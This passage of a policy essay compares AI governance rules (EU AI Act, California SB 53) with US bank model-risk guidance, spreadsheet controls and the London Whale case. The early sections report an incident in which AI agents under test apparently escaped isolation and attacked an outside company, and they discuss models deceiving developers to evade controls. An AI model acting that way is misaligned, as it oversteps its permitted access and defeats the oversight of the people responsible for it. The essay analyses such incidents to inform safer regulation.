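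Anthropic had itself pledged earlier to give embedded evaluators that level of access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports can't replace a check before a particular run.

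### Research and internal use under the law

Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI's prototype seems to fit that description.

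The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent's escape from a simulation probably doesn't meet that definition, because nobody planned a real-world test. Other EU laws, including data protection law, still apply to research.

Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If A's staff used an unreleased model to run a service for customers, A couldn't safely treat that use as research. A model that helps staff write code for A's products is harder to classify.

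If a model reaches the market, the duties also cover its development, because the European Commission treats everything from the large pre-training run onwards as one lifecycle. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should set trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, based on factors such as time, training compute or access to tools. They must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market, and they agree to continue development only if the systemic risk is acceptable. These rules would cover A's internal checkpoint of M, since M was on its way to release, but might not cover a prototype that A never meant to release, even if it was more dangerous.

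California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, which the law identifies by training compute, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. M is too small to be covered. Covered developers must review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, as well as before deploying it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

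SB 53 is less strict about tests. Giving a model to an outside company mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an evaluator without first publishing a transparency report. The law's duty to report critical safety incidents might not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met either condition.

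California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says a win for the state would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments.

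OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If California wins, a developer could be liable for an unsafe test even if it never meant to release the model, but courts would mostly decide such cases after the damage was done.

### Which experiments need a review

The main objection to reviewing internal work is that it could halt research. Researchers run many small experiments, often without knowing what they will find, and they learn how dangerous a model is partly by running it. OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection, as the company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that researchers couldn't proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the new requirements, according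 to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Competition makes such delays more harmful to a company. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry.

The usual reply is to set the depth of review by what a model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI already does this by requiring monitoring for tool use from Sol's level upwards and reserving its strictest security for Astra and cyber work. Developer A might use four levels:

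| Experiment | Main danger | Check before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| A small, weak model trains without tools | A wasted run | None beyond a log entry |
| M's checkpoint without refusal training answers questions offline | Theft or misuse by staff | Who has access to the weights |
| The same checkpoint takes a hacking test with tools | An attack on a real system | Isolation, live monitoring and a tested way to stop the run |
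| Staff connect the checkpoint to company code and email | Leaked data or damaged systems | Behaviour tests, limited permissions and monitoring |

A wouldn't have to repeat the third check for every experiment. It could approve a test environment once and let researchers use it for hundreds of runs, until the network, the tools or the model's level of capability changed. Monitoring also takes less compute when it is selective. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If A monitored a tenth of its inference at that rate, its total inference compute would rise by about 2%.

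Sorting experiments this way requires A to judge a model's capability before testing it thoroughly, and size alone isn't enough to judge by. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, yet OpenAI considered it more capable. A could put each new model in the same tier as its most capable existing model until tests justified a lower tier. It could also start with smaller training runs, as OpenAI did before resuming its largest.

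Access is just as easy to misjudge. The agents in the Hugging Face test officially had no direct internet access, so a form that covered only permitted connections would have put them in a low tier. For a model that is good at hacking, A should also cover what the agent could reach if the isolation failed.

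## How bank rules decide whether a spreadsheet is a model

Banks had to decide which tools deserve a full review long before AI developers did. A large bank's calculations range from a formula that adds up a column to a program that estimates how much capital the bank needs, and independent experts can't check them all. For 15 years US banks sorted these tools using SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which defines a model more narrowly.

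### The 2011 definition

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to input data to produce quantitative estimates. The type of software didn't matter, so a spreadsheet formula could qualify.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) describes a model as having three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component turns the estimates into information managers can use. In a forecast of credit card losses, these might be a file of card balances, a formula and a monthly chart for the lending committee.

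SR 11-7 called for validation of every part of a model. Validation checks that a model works as intended, and is done mostly by people who neither built it nor use it. A spreadsheet could therefore come under review without being a model itself. If a sheet adds up the card balances that go into a forecasting formula, it belongs to the model's input component, and a mistake in the sum makes the forecast wrong even if the formula is good.

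A stand-alone spreadsheet was harder to classify. Suppose a bank multiplies $200 million of loans by an assumed loss rate of 3% and sets aside $6 million. The spreadsheet is a model on a broad reading of the definition, because it applies an assumption to data to estimate a loss. On a narrow reading it isn't, because the definition requires theories, techniques and assumptions, all three, and multiplying by a guess involves no theory. The wording supports both readings. Either way, the bank is $4 million short if the true loss rate is 5%.

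Expert scorecards raised a similar problem. A lender might give a company up to 40 points for cash flow, 30 for collateral and 30 for the quality of its management, using weights that experienced loan officers chose without fitting them to data. SR 11-7 covered methods whose inputs rested on expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative. It also mentioned models that rank risks, so a scorecard didn't have to produce a probability to qualify. It was better to treat scorecards as models, at least where the bank used the score to set interest rates or lending limits, although a sceptic could object that a total of 62 points only records the loan officer's opinion as a number and doesn't estimate anything.

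People argued about the label "model" because it determined how much work followed. A model needed validation, a place in the bank's inventory and a review at least once a year. Under a footnote, more qualitative methods outside the definition needed only "a rigorous control process". A team that persuaded its bank that its spreadsheet wasn't a model still had to control it, but could avoid the annual review.

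### What the new wording changes

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still requires a model to be a quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, but most of the definition's wording between those two elements is different.

| SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A quantitative method | A "complex" quantitative method | Simple methods drop out |
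| Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Statistical, economic or financial theories | Mathematics alone isn't enough |
| "Theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "Theories" | An assumption with no theory behind it isn't enough |
| Expressly covers expert judgment as an input | No such sentence in the definition | Scorecards lose their clearest route in |
| Describes three components | No such description | Sheets that feed a model are no longer expressly part of it |
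| Leaves out "more qualitative approaches" | Leaves out simple arithmetic, rules without such theories, and generative and agentic AI | The exclusions reach many more tools |

The agencies don't define "complex", the first word of the new definition. A regression that predicts default from a single variable is statistical, but few statisticians would call it complex, so it may no longer count as a model. Alternatively, the exclusion of simple arithmetic may explain what "complex" means, in which case anything based on statistical theory is complex enough. The second reading seems better, because SR 26-2 already allows light treatment of models that matter little to the bank, so there is no need to exclude them from the definition.

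Dropping "mathematical" affects tools such as interpolation, which estimates a missing value from its neighbours. If the five-year interest rate is 4.0% and the ten-year rate is 4.5%, a straight line between them puts the seven-year rate at 4.2%. This is a mathematical technique that produces an estimate, so it fitted the 2011 text. A bank can now say that it involves no financial theory and that the calculation is simple arithmetic. A bank can exclude the loan sheet with the 3% assumption on the same grounds.

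SR 26-2 excludes a deterministic rule-based process only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins its design or use. A process doesn't qualify just by always giving the same output for the same input, which most machine-learned credit scores also do once trained. Suppose a bank blocks foreign card payments above $500. The rule is outside the guidance if a manager picked $500 because it was a round number, but not if analysts got it by fitting a curve to past fraud losses, because a statistical theory then underpins the rule. The code is identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out where the number came from.

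It is unclear whether expert scorecards still count as models. The agencies removed the sentence that covered them, but SR 26-2 still discusses models whose design "relies substantially on expert judgment" and recommends checking that judgment against results. A bank now has to ask whether the scorecard's points are based on an economic theory. Usually they are based on a loose one, such as the idea that companies with more cash repay more often, so people can argue for either classification.

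### Footnote 3 and the missing request for information

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. In the same footnote, the agencies say they expect a bank's own risk management and governance to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, which includes the excluded spreadsheets as well as the excluded AI.

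The agencies don't define "generative" or "agentic", which matters when a bank uses a language model as a credit model. Suppose a bank downloads Model M, the open-weight model from the earlier example, and uses it to estimate each loan applicant's probability of default from their application. M meets the definition of a model because it is complex, uses statistical learning and produces a quantitative estimate, but the footnote appears to exclude it as generative. The rules would cover a small neural network that the bank trained on the same applications to predict the same probability.

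The boundary is harder to maintain if the bank feeds M's answer into an ordinary regression. SR 26-2 covers the regression and lists the quality of a model's inputs among the sources of its risk. Whoever validates the regression would therefore have to ask how M produces its answer, even though the guidance doesn't cover M itself.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance in April, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. It was still only planned on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and does not appear to have been published by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request that mentions agentic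 AI, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

One source in a Reuters story published by CNA said that AI was already coming up in every bank examination. The story's sources also said that supervisors were assessing it with existing frameworks, including model risk management. If so, examiners were applying model-risk ideas to some of the systems that the agencies had just excluded from their model-risk guidance. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), regulators were asking what limits banks placed on AI agents, whether banks could trace the agents' decisions and how they could shut the agents down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

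On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners to use in this work. The title is the federal government's new name for AI, and the term can refer to systems no more capable than a chatbot. The OCC (2026) says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI, while the April principles apply to other AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also treats some model-risk principles as potentially instructive for generative and agentic AI, with the scope and frequency of the work adapted to each use.

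The OCC's framework classifies an AI tool mainly by what could go wrong. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that place each use in one of four tiers: the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. An agent can move to a higher tier when the bank lets it make payments, even if the underlying model stays the same.

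But the framework is advice for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. It also comes from one agency, the OCC, which Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI. State bank supervisors had published one in September.

### Five tools under both texts

Five common tools show where the boundary has moved.

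| Tool | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A sheet that sums loan balances | Not a model alone, but possibly part of one | Outside: simple arithmetic |
| A sheet that estimates default probability by regression | Model | Model, unless "complex" excludes simple regressions |
| A fixed overdraft rule | Probably not a model | Outside, unless one of the three kinds of theory underpins it |
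| A machine-learned credit score | Model | Model |
| A language-model agent that drafts credit memos | Disputable | Outside: generative and agentic AI |

The first sheet reports a fact about the bank's accounts and estimates nothing, so it wasn't a model in 2011 either. The new text explicitly excludes arithmetic in spreadsheets.

That exclusion is for simple arithmetic, though, and not for everything in a spreadsheet. Suppose the second sheet estimates an applicant's probability of default from d, the ratio of debt to income:

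p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 5d))

With d at 0.4, the sheet gives a probability of 12%. The formula fits in one cell and looks like arithmetic, but someone got the 4 and the 5 by fitting a curve to past loans. If an employee later changes the 5 to a 6, the estimate rises to 17% and the sheet shows no error. The guidance should cover this sort of tool, and it does on the better reading of "complex".

Under the overdraft rule, a bank might pay any card transaction that leaves an account no more than $100 overdrawn and decline the rest. The rule produces a decision rather than an estimate, so it probably fell outside the 2011 definition. It also falls outside the new definition if nobody used statistics or economics to choose the $100 limit.

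Both texts cover the credit score. SR 26-2 is now the main federal guidance on model risk for such scores, because the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring on the same day.

The agent reads a company's accounts, looks up news about it and drafts a memo on whether to lend. The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, so a version whose memo included a 4% chance of default could have counted as a model, while a version that wrote only prose would not. The footnote in SR 26-2 excludes both versions.

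The guidance now excludes both balance sheet totals and AI agents. Totals are simple enough that they hardly need guidance, while agents are so new that the agencies aren't ready to advise on them.

### What coverage now means for a bank

Being covered by the guidance also matters less than it did, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner can't fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance on how to validate its credit score, but can act if the bank's reliance on a bad score amounts to an unsafe practice.

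The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does things community banks don't usually do. The FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance set a similar threshold of $1 billion. A bank with $10 billion in assets and a few conventional models was therefore in the expected audience for that version, but isn't in the expected audience for the new guidance.

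### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took the opposite course in SS1/23, a supervisory statement effective from 17 May 2024. Its definition, as reproduced by Better Regulation, keeps most of SR 11-7's wording but replaces "quantitative estimates" with "output", which can be quantitative or qualitative. That makes it easier to count the memo-drafting agent as a model, though some doubt remains because the PRA (2023) also describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and a memo may be none of these. Spreadsheets can qualify too. Katalysys' *Implementing Model Risk Management Principles (SS1/23)*, a consultancy's guide, says models can range from sophisticated systems to Excel applications that business staff build for themselves.

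The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) also covers deterministic quantitative methods that aren't models. If such a method is complex and materially affects business decisions, a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model-risk framework to it. All other deterministic quantitative methods should have sound, clearly documented controls. The PRA explains that computing power has allowed these methods to become vastly more complex and more statistical.

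The two countries therefore treat complexity differently. Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud with 3,000 handwritten rules that interact in ways no single employee understands. In the US, SR 26-2 doesn't cover the system, however complex it is, as long as it isn't based on any of the three kinds of theory. In the UK, its complexity is a reason to treat it somewhat like a model. The PRA kept this approach despite objections from some firms during the consultation, according to PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks*.

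The British PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) covers more tools than its definition of a model suggests, but it applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. A British bank without that permission could rely on a machine-learned credit score and not be covered by the statement.

Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has gone further on AI. Its revised Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, as well as methods based on judgmental assumptions. A model only has to process input data into results, so a Canadian bank would find it hard to argue that its memo-drafting agent or its expert scorecard falls outside the definition. The regulator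 asks institutions to match the depth of their review to each model's risk, which makes a wide definition easier to apply.

### Whether the narrower definition is better

The agencies attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. The case for it is mostly about effort, because specialists who spend time deciding whether a column of sums is a model have less time for the credit score. Under a broad definition, people can also gain from clever arguments about labels, as the dispute over "theories, techniques, and assumptions" shows.

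There is also a decent technical case for treating generative AI separately. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. That works for a credit score, because if a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% probability of default, about 50 should default. It doesn't work for a credit memo, because the loan's outcome doesn't show whether the memo was careful. An agent's behaviour can also change after validation if a vendor updates the model or somebody edits the prompt. Steptoe points out that the OCC's November framework recognises this weakness of one-time validation.

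This is an argument for different guidance, but banks have so far received little. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says bankers have been left to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, acknowledges the silence but says banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools.

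A more serious criticism is that SR 26-2 sorts tools by technique, which is a poor guide to the harm they can do. The OCC itself says in its November framework that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April guidance excludes both tools, regardless of the difference in risk between them.

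The exclusion could even give a bank a reason to choose a less predictable tool. Suppose a bank no longer wants to validate its machine-learned credit score, so it has a language-model agent rate applicants instead. The agent is harder to test and explain, but it falls outside the guidance that covered the score. The bank would still be supervised, because fair-lending and consumer protection laws apply to both tools and examiners are already asking about agents. However, it would lose the agencies' most detailed advice on testing, which it would need more for the agent than for the score.

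## How banks control calculations that fall outside the definition

SR 26-2 lets each bank choose its own controls for excluded tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up loan balances. Banks usually set these controls in a policy on end-user computing tools, which are the spreadsheets, scripts and small databases that business staff build outside the IT department's controls.

### Finding, ranking and checking the files

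US supervisors described most of the usual controls in 1989, when desktop computers were spreading through bank offices. The Federal Home Loan Bank System's *Thrift Bulletin 29* reproduces a joint policy statement warning that managers relied on figures from these computers for important decisions, even though controls hadn't kept up. Supervisors replaced the bulletin with more general booklets on information technology in 2003 and 2004, but it is still a good guide to what a bank has to do.

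A bank first has to find the tools, which is hard because people can create spreadsheets without telling anyone. Large companies may have thousands of these files, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Sprawl* (2010). A bank can search its shared drives automatically or ask each department which files it depends on. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a guide to this work in 2010. According to the finance magazine CFO, the guide advises auditors who have no inventory to start with the tools used in the financial close, when a company finalises its accounts for a period.

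The bank then lists the tools in an inventory and ranks them. BCS's *Reducing business risk when your users create solutions*, from a professional body for computing, says a good policy names a business owner and a technical owner for each tool and grades it by complexity and business risk. A sheet that plans staff holidays would rank near the bottom, and one that totals overdue loans for a regulatory report would rank near the top. The bank might control the second sheet like this:

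| Control | What staff do | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Many people can read the sheet, but only two can edit it | A colleague types over a formula |
| Version control | Editors check the approved copy out and back in | The report uses last quarter's file |
| Independent checking | Someone who didn't enter the data compares the total with the bank's loan system | The sum leaves out some loans |
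| Change log | Editors record each change, the reason for it and who made it, then retest the sheet | Nobody can explain why the total moved |

The 1989 statement also called for written documentation, because often only a tool's builder knew how it worked. Auditors check whether staff follow the policy. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends doing this every year for critical tools and treating any problem as a control weakness.

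These controls require no knowledge of statistics or AI, and Developer A could use them for its spreadsheet of Model M's test scores. A colleague who compared the number of tests included in the total with the number A had run would notice that 30 were missing.

### The London Whale spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his positions were so large. He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it should lose on 95 trading days out of 100.

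Iksil's positions pushed the office over that limit four days in a row in January 2012, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half. Staff ran the new model through spreadsheets they updated by hand. A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. An internal group reviewing the model found the spreadsheet process "error prone", according to CFO's summary of the report by JPMorgan's own task force.

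Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the task force blamed a faulty formula for lowering the VaR. An unsigned case summary, Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, says the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. For example, if the annual cost of insuring a bond rises from 1.00% to 1.10% of its value, the change is 0.10 percentage points. Dividing by the average, 1.05, gives a move of 9.5%, but dividing by the sum, 2.10, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every move and makes the portfolio look much less volatile than it is.

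For the first quarter of 2012, JPMorgan reported a VaR of $67 million for the office. It later restated the figure as $129 million using the old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. Readers couldn't have spotted the problem by comparing the original figure with the year before, because both methods gave $60 million for the first quarter of 2011. The formula may not explain the whole $62 million gap, since the two methods could also have differed in other ways that the bank hadn't yet disclosed.

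The positions that lost the money were already large enough to break the limit under the old model, so the spreadsheet error didn't create them. But it made them look less risky, which removed one reason to reduce them. Managers stopped the trading 53 days after the switch, when the chief investment officer learned that the portfolio had broken a different limit.

A correct VaR might not have stopped the traders sooner, because they and their managers disregarded several other limits that quarter. The task force found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. In a March 2013 report, US Senate investigators criticised the trading strategy, the accounting for the derivatives and the risk controls, as the task force had. Forensic Legibility adds that the office could propose a new way of measuring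 its risk while the old one showed it was over the limit.

The spreadsheets in this case were part of a model, so SR 11-7 already called for their validation, although the case is often told as a warning about uncontrolled spreadsheets. The better lesson is that someone independent has to recalculate a few results, whether or not the bank calls the file a model. Working out a single day's move by hand would have exposed the error in the formula.

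### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Researchers have found errors in most of the working spreadsheets they have examined closely. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises a review by Panko, who found at least one error in 94% of 88 spreadsheets. In the 43 for which he had a cell error rate, an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong. In an earlier count in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), the more recent audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. The rate across all 367 spreadsheets in that count was only 24%, but most of the older audits used methods that would probably have missed the majority of errors.

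Even careful work produces high rates because a large sheet gives people so many chances to make a mistake. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) expresses this as a formula. If a proportion p of formulas are wrong, a sheet with n different formulas has this chance of containing at least one error:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The paper cites field audits that found errors in 0.38% to 2.5% of cells. If those rates applied to formulas, a sheet with 100 different formulas would have a 32% chance of containing at least one error at the low rate and a 92% chance at the high rate.

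It is less certain whether the errors matter. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and the US accounting law of that name, cites a study that found significant errors in 91% of spreadsheets. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) describes an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. The researchers discussed each suspected error with the developer and measured how much correcting it changed the results. They found that many errors had little or no effect and that devastating ones were rare, but they treat these conclusions as hypotheses because the sample is too small to confirm them.

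These studies are at least 17 years old, definitions of a significant error vary, and auditors may choose files they already suspect. A bank should still expect mistakes in its large spreadsheets, but an error rate doesn't show which ones will cost it money. That is a good reason to rank files by how much harm an error in each could do before checking them.

Auditors can also save time by looking for copied mistakes. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports 1,832 errors in 78 spreadsheets, but these fell into 109 groups because people had copied faulty formulas between cells. With equivalent formulas grouped together, only one formula cell in five needed a detailed check.

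### Grading the tools that are models

SR 26-2 also ranks the models within its definition by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. A model used to meet a regulatory requirement or manage the bank's financial risk generally counts as riskier than one used for other purposes. Either exposure or purpose can be enough to justify closer oversight.

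Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions, and it depends on the quality of its inputs. The guidance says to consider inherent risk in the context of materiality but gives no formula for combining the two.

Suppose a bank uses a simple regression to approve $1 billion of loans and a neural network to predict how many customers will visit each branch. The network has more inherent risk because it is more complex, but a bad forecast only makes customers queue for longer, so the bank should devote far more effort to the regression. If it considers the network immaterial, it may only need to keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter, such as a plan to close branches based on the forecasts.

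### A simple sheet that feeds a credit model

Suppose the regression is the one-cell formula from the previous section, p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 5d)), where p is the probability of default and d is the applicant's debt divided by income. A separate spreadsheet adds up each applicant's debts. It only does addition, so on its own it falls outside SR 26-2.

An applicant earns $100,000 and owes $40,000, so d is 0.4 and the probability of default is 12%. If the sum leaves out the last loan, of $10,000, d falls to 0.3 and the probability to 7.6%. Suppose every borrower in the $1 billion portfolio resembles this applicant and the bank loses half of any loan that defaults. If the same mistake affects them all, the bank's estimate of losses falls from about $60 million to $38 million, although the credit model has not changed.

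The bank could classify the sheet in three ways:

- As a separate tool, it would come under the end-user computing policy. The danger is that someone gives it a low rank because it only adds.
- As an input, it would come up when the bank validates the credit model, because SR 26-2 includes data quality in model testing. But the validator might look at a sample of the data without opening the spreadsheet.
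- As part of the model, it would get the most thorough review, and any change to its formulas would count as a change to the model. That is a lot of work for a column of sums.

It is probably best to treat the spreadsheet as an input to the model and control it as a separate tool, ranked by the importance of the model it feeds. Each one's inventory entry would list the other, so whoever edits the spreadsheet would know to tell the model's owner. An independent checker would compare the debts in the spreadsheet with the original loan records. The bank could also find a mistake by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but that might take a year, and staff might blame the regression instead of the spreadsheet.

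If the same faulty sheet also feeds the models that set interest rates and reserves, the bank would approve too many loans, charge too little for them and set aside too little for losses. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk, meaning the risk from models that depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods. Comparing the three models wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all of them would understate the risk. A reviewer who looked at each model separately could also underestimate how much depends on the sheet. An inventory of models helps only if it also records these connections.

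### New uses and models from vendors

A model's grade can change even if its code doesn't. When a bank uses a model for something new, SR 26-2 recommends considering further analysis of that use and its limits, and reviewing the existing controls. For example, if a bank starts using its consumer credit model for small businesses, the old validation shows little about how well the model predicts their defaults, because a shop owner's personal income may be a poor guide to whether the shop can repay.

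The guidance sets no numerical threshold for changes to the model itself. The timing and depth of validation depend partly on how often the model changes and by how much. Adding a variable to the regression would probably justify repeating the validation, but correcting a spelling mistake in a report wouldn't. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use.

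Vendor models are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. SR 26-2 still recommends understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and validating it with the bank's own staff or outside experts. A bank that can't inspect the model could run it on past applicants and compare the scores with their repayment records. It could also change one input at a time to see whether the score changes sensibly. If a higher income makes an applicant look riskier, the bank should ask the vendor why.

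These tests are limited because past applicants may differ from future ones, and the bank may not know whether the vendor trained the model on records that overlap with its test data. The bank can ask for better information before signing the contract, while the vendor is still trying to make the sale. After buying the model, the bank still has to keep comparing predictions with results. If it adjusts the model for its own customers, it should also document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

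### What grading costs

Grading lets a bank review a material model thoroughly and record a trivial one in a short list entry. Under a yes-or-no definition, both could get the same treatment.

Grading also gives people less reason to argue over whether something is a "model", but they may argue over its grade instead. A lending team that wants to avoid a review has an incentive to describe its model as immaterial. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to force a change. JPMorgan had a review process, but some of its risk managers doubted their own independence. A bank can make low grades harder to abuse by having someone outside the team confirm them and checking a random sample each year.

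If a bank has 5,000 end-user computing tools and spends 20 minutes listing and ranking each one, the inventory takes about 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one employee. Spending two days checking each of the 200 most important files would take another 400 working days. Smaller banks have fewer tools to list, but also fewer employees to do the work. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year.

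A bank can reduce the work by starting with its most important reports and decisions and tracing their figures back to the files that produced them. This would miss some unimportant spreadsheets, but it would find the sheet of debts behind the credit model. The bank would have to repeat the tracing when those reports or decisions changed, because staff can build a new spreadsheet in an afternoon.

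## Regulating the company instead of the model

US bank examiners can ask about a spreadsheet that falls outside the model-risk guidance, because they supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose something similar for the largest AI developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to a company based on the company's characteristics, and should then cover its risky activities as a whole. Under such a law, Developer A would owe the same duties whether or not its latest checkpoint of Model M counted as a new model.

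Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so the wording would not cover a bank that spent heavily on fraud detection software. The amount is an illustration, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

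### Why models and uses are poor targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute thresholds are becoming a worse proxy for danger. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It beat many larger models at maths and coding, but almost certainly used too little compute to have fallen under SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill.

Compute is also hard to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, the developer has to decide whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning from its users, all the compute spent running it might count as training. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to design a more efficient architecture, then train a powerful successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these points, but two states might settle them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that the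 other's does not.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. But this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public currently depends on developers to look for them.

Some risks don't come from a single model. A thief might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with that information. Each might pass its own review, but the two could be dangerous together.

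They are also reluctant to regulate uses. A proposed Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. Users also can do little to detect deceptive behaviour that a model learned in training.

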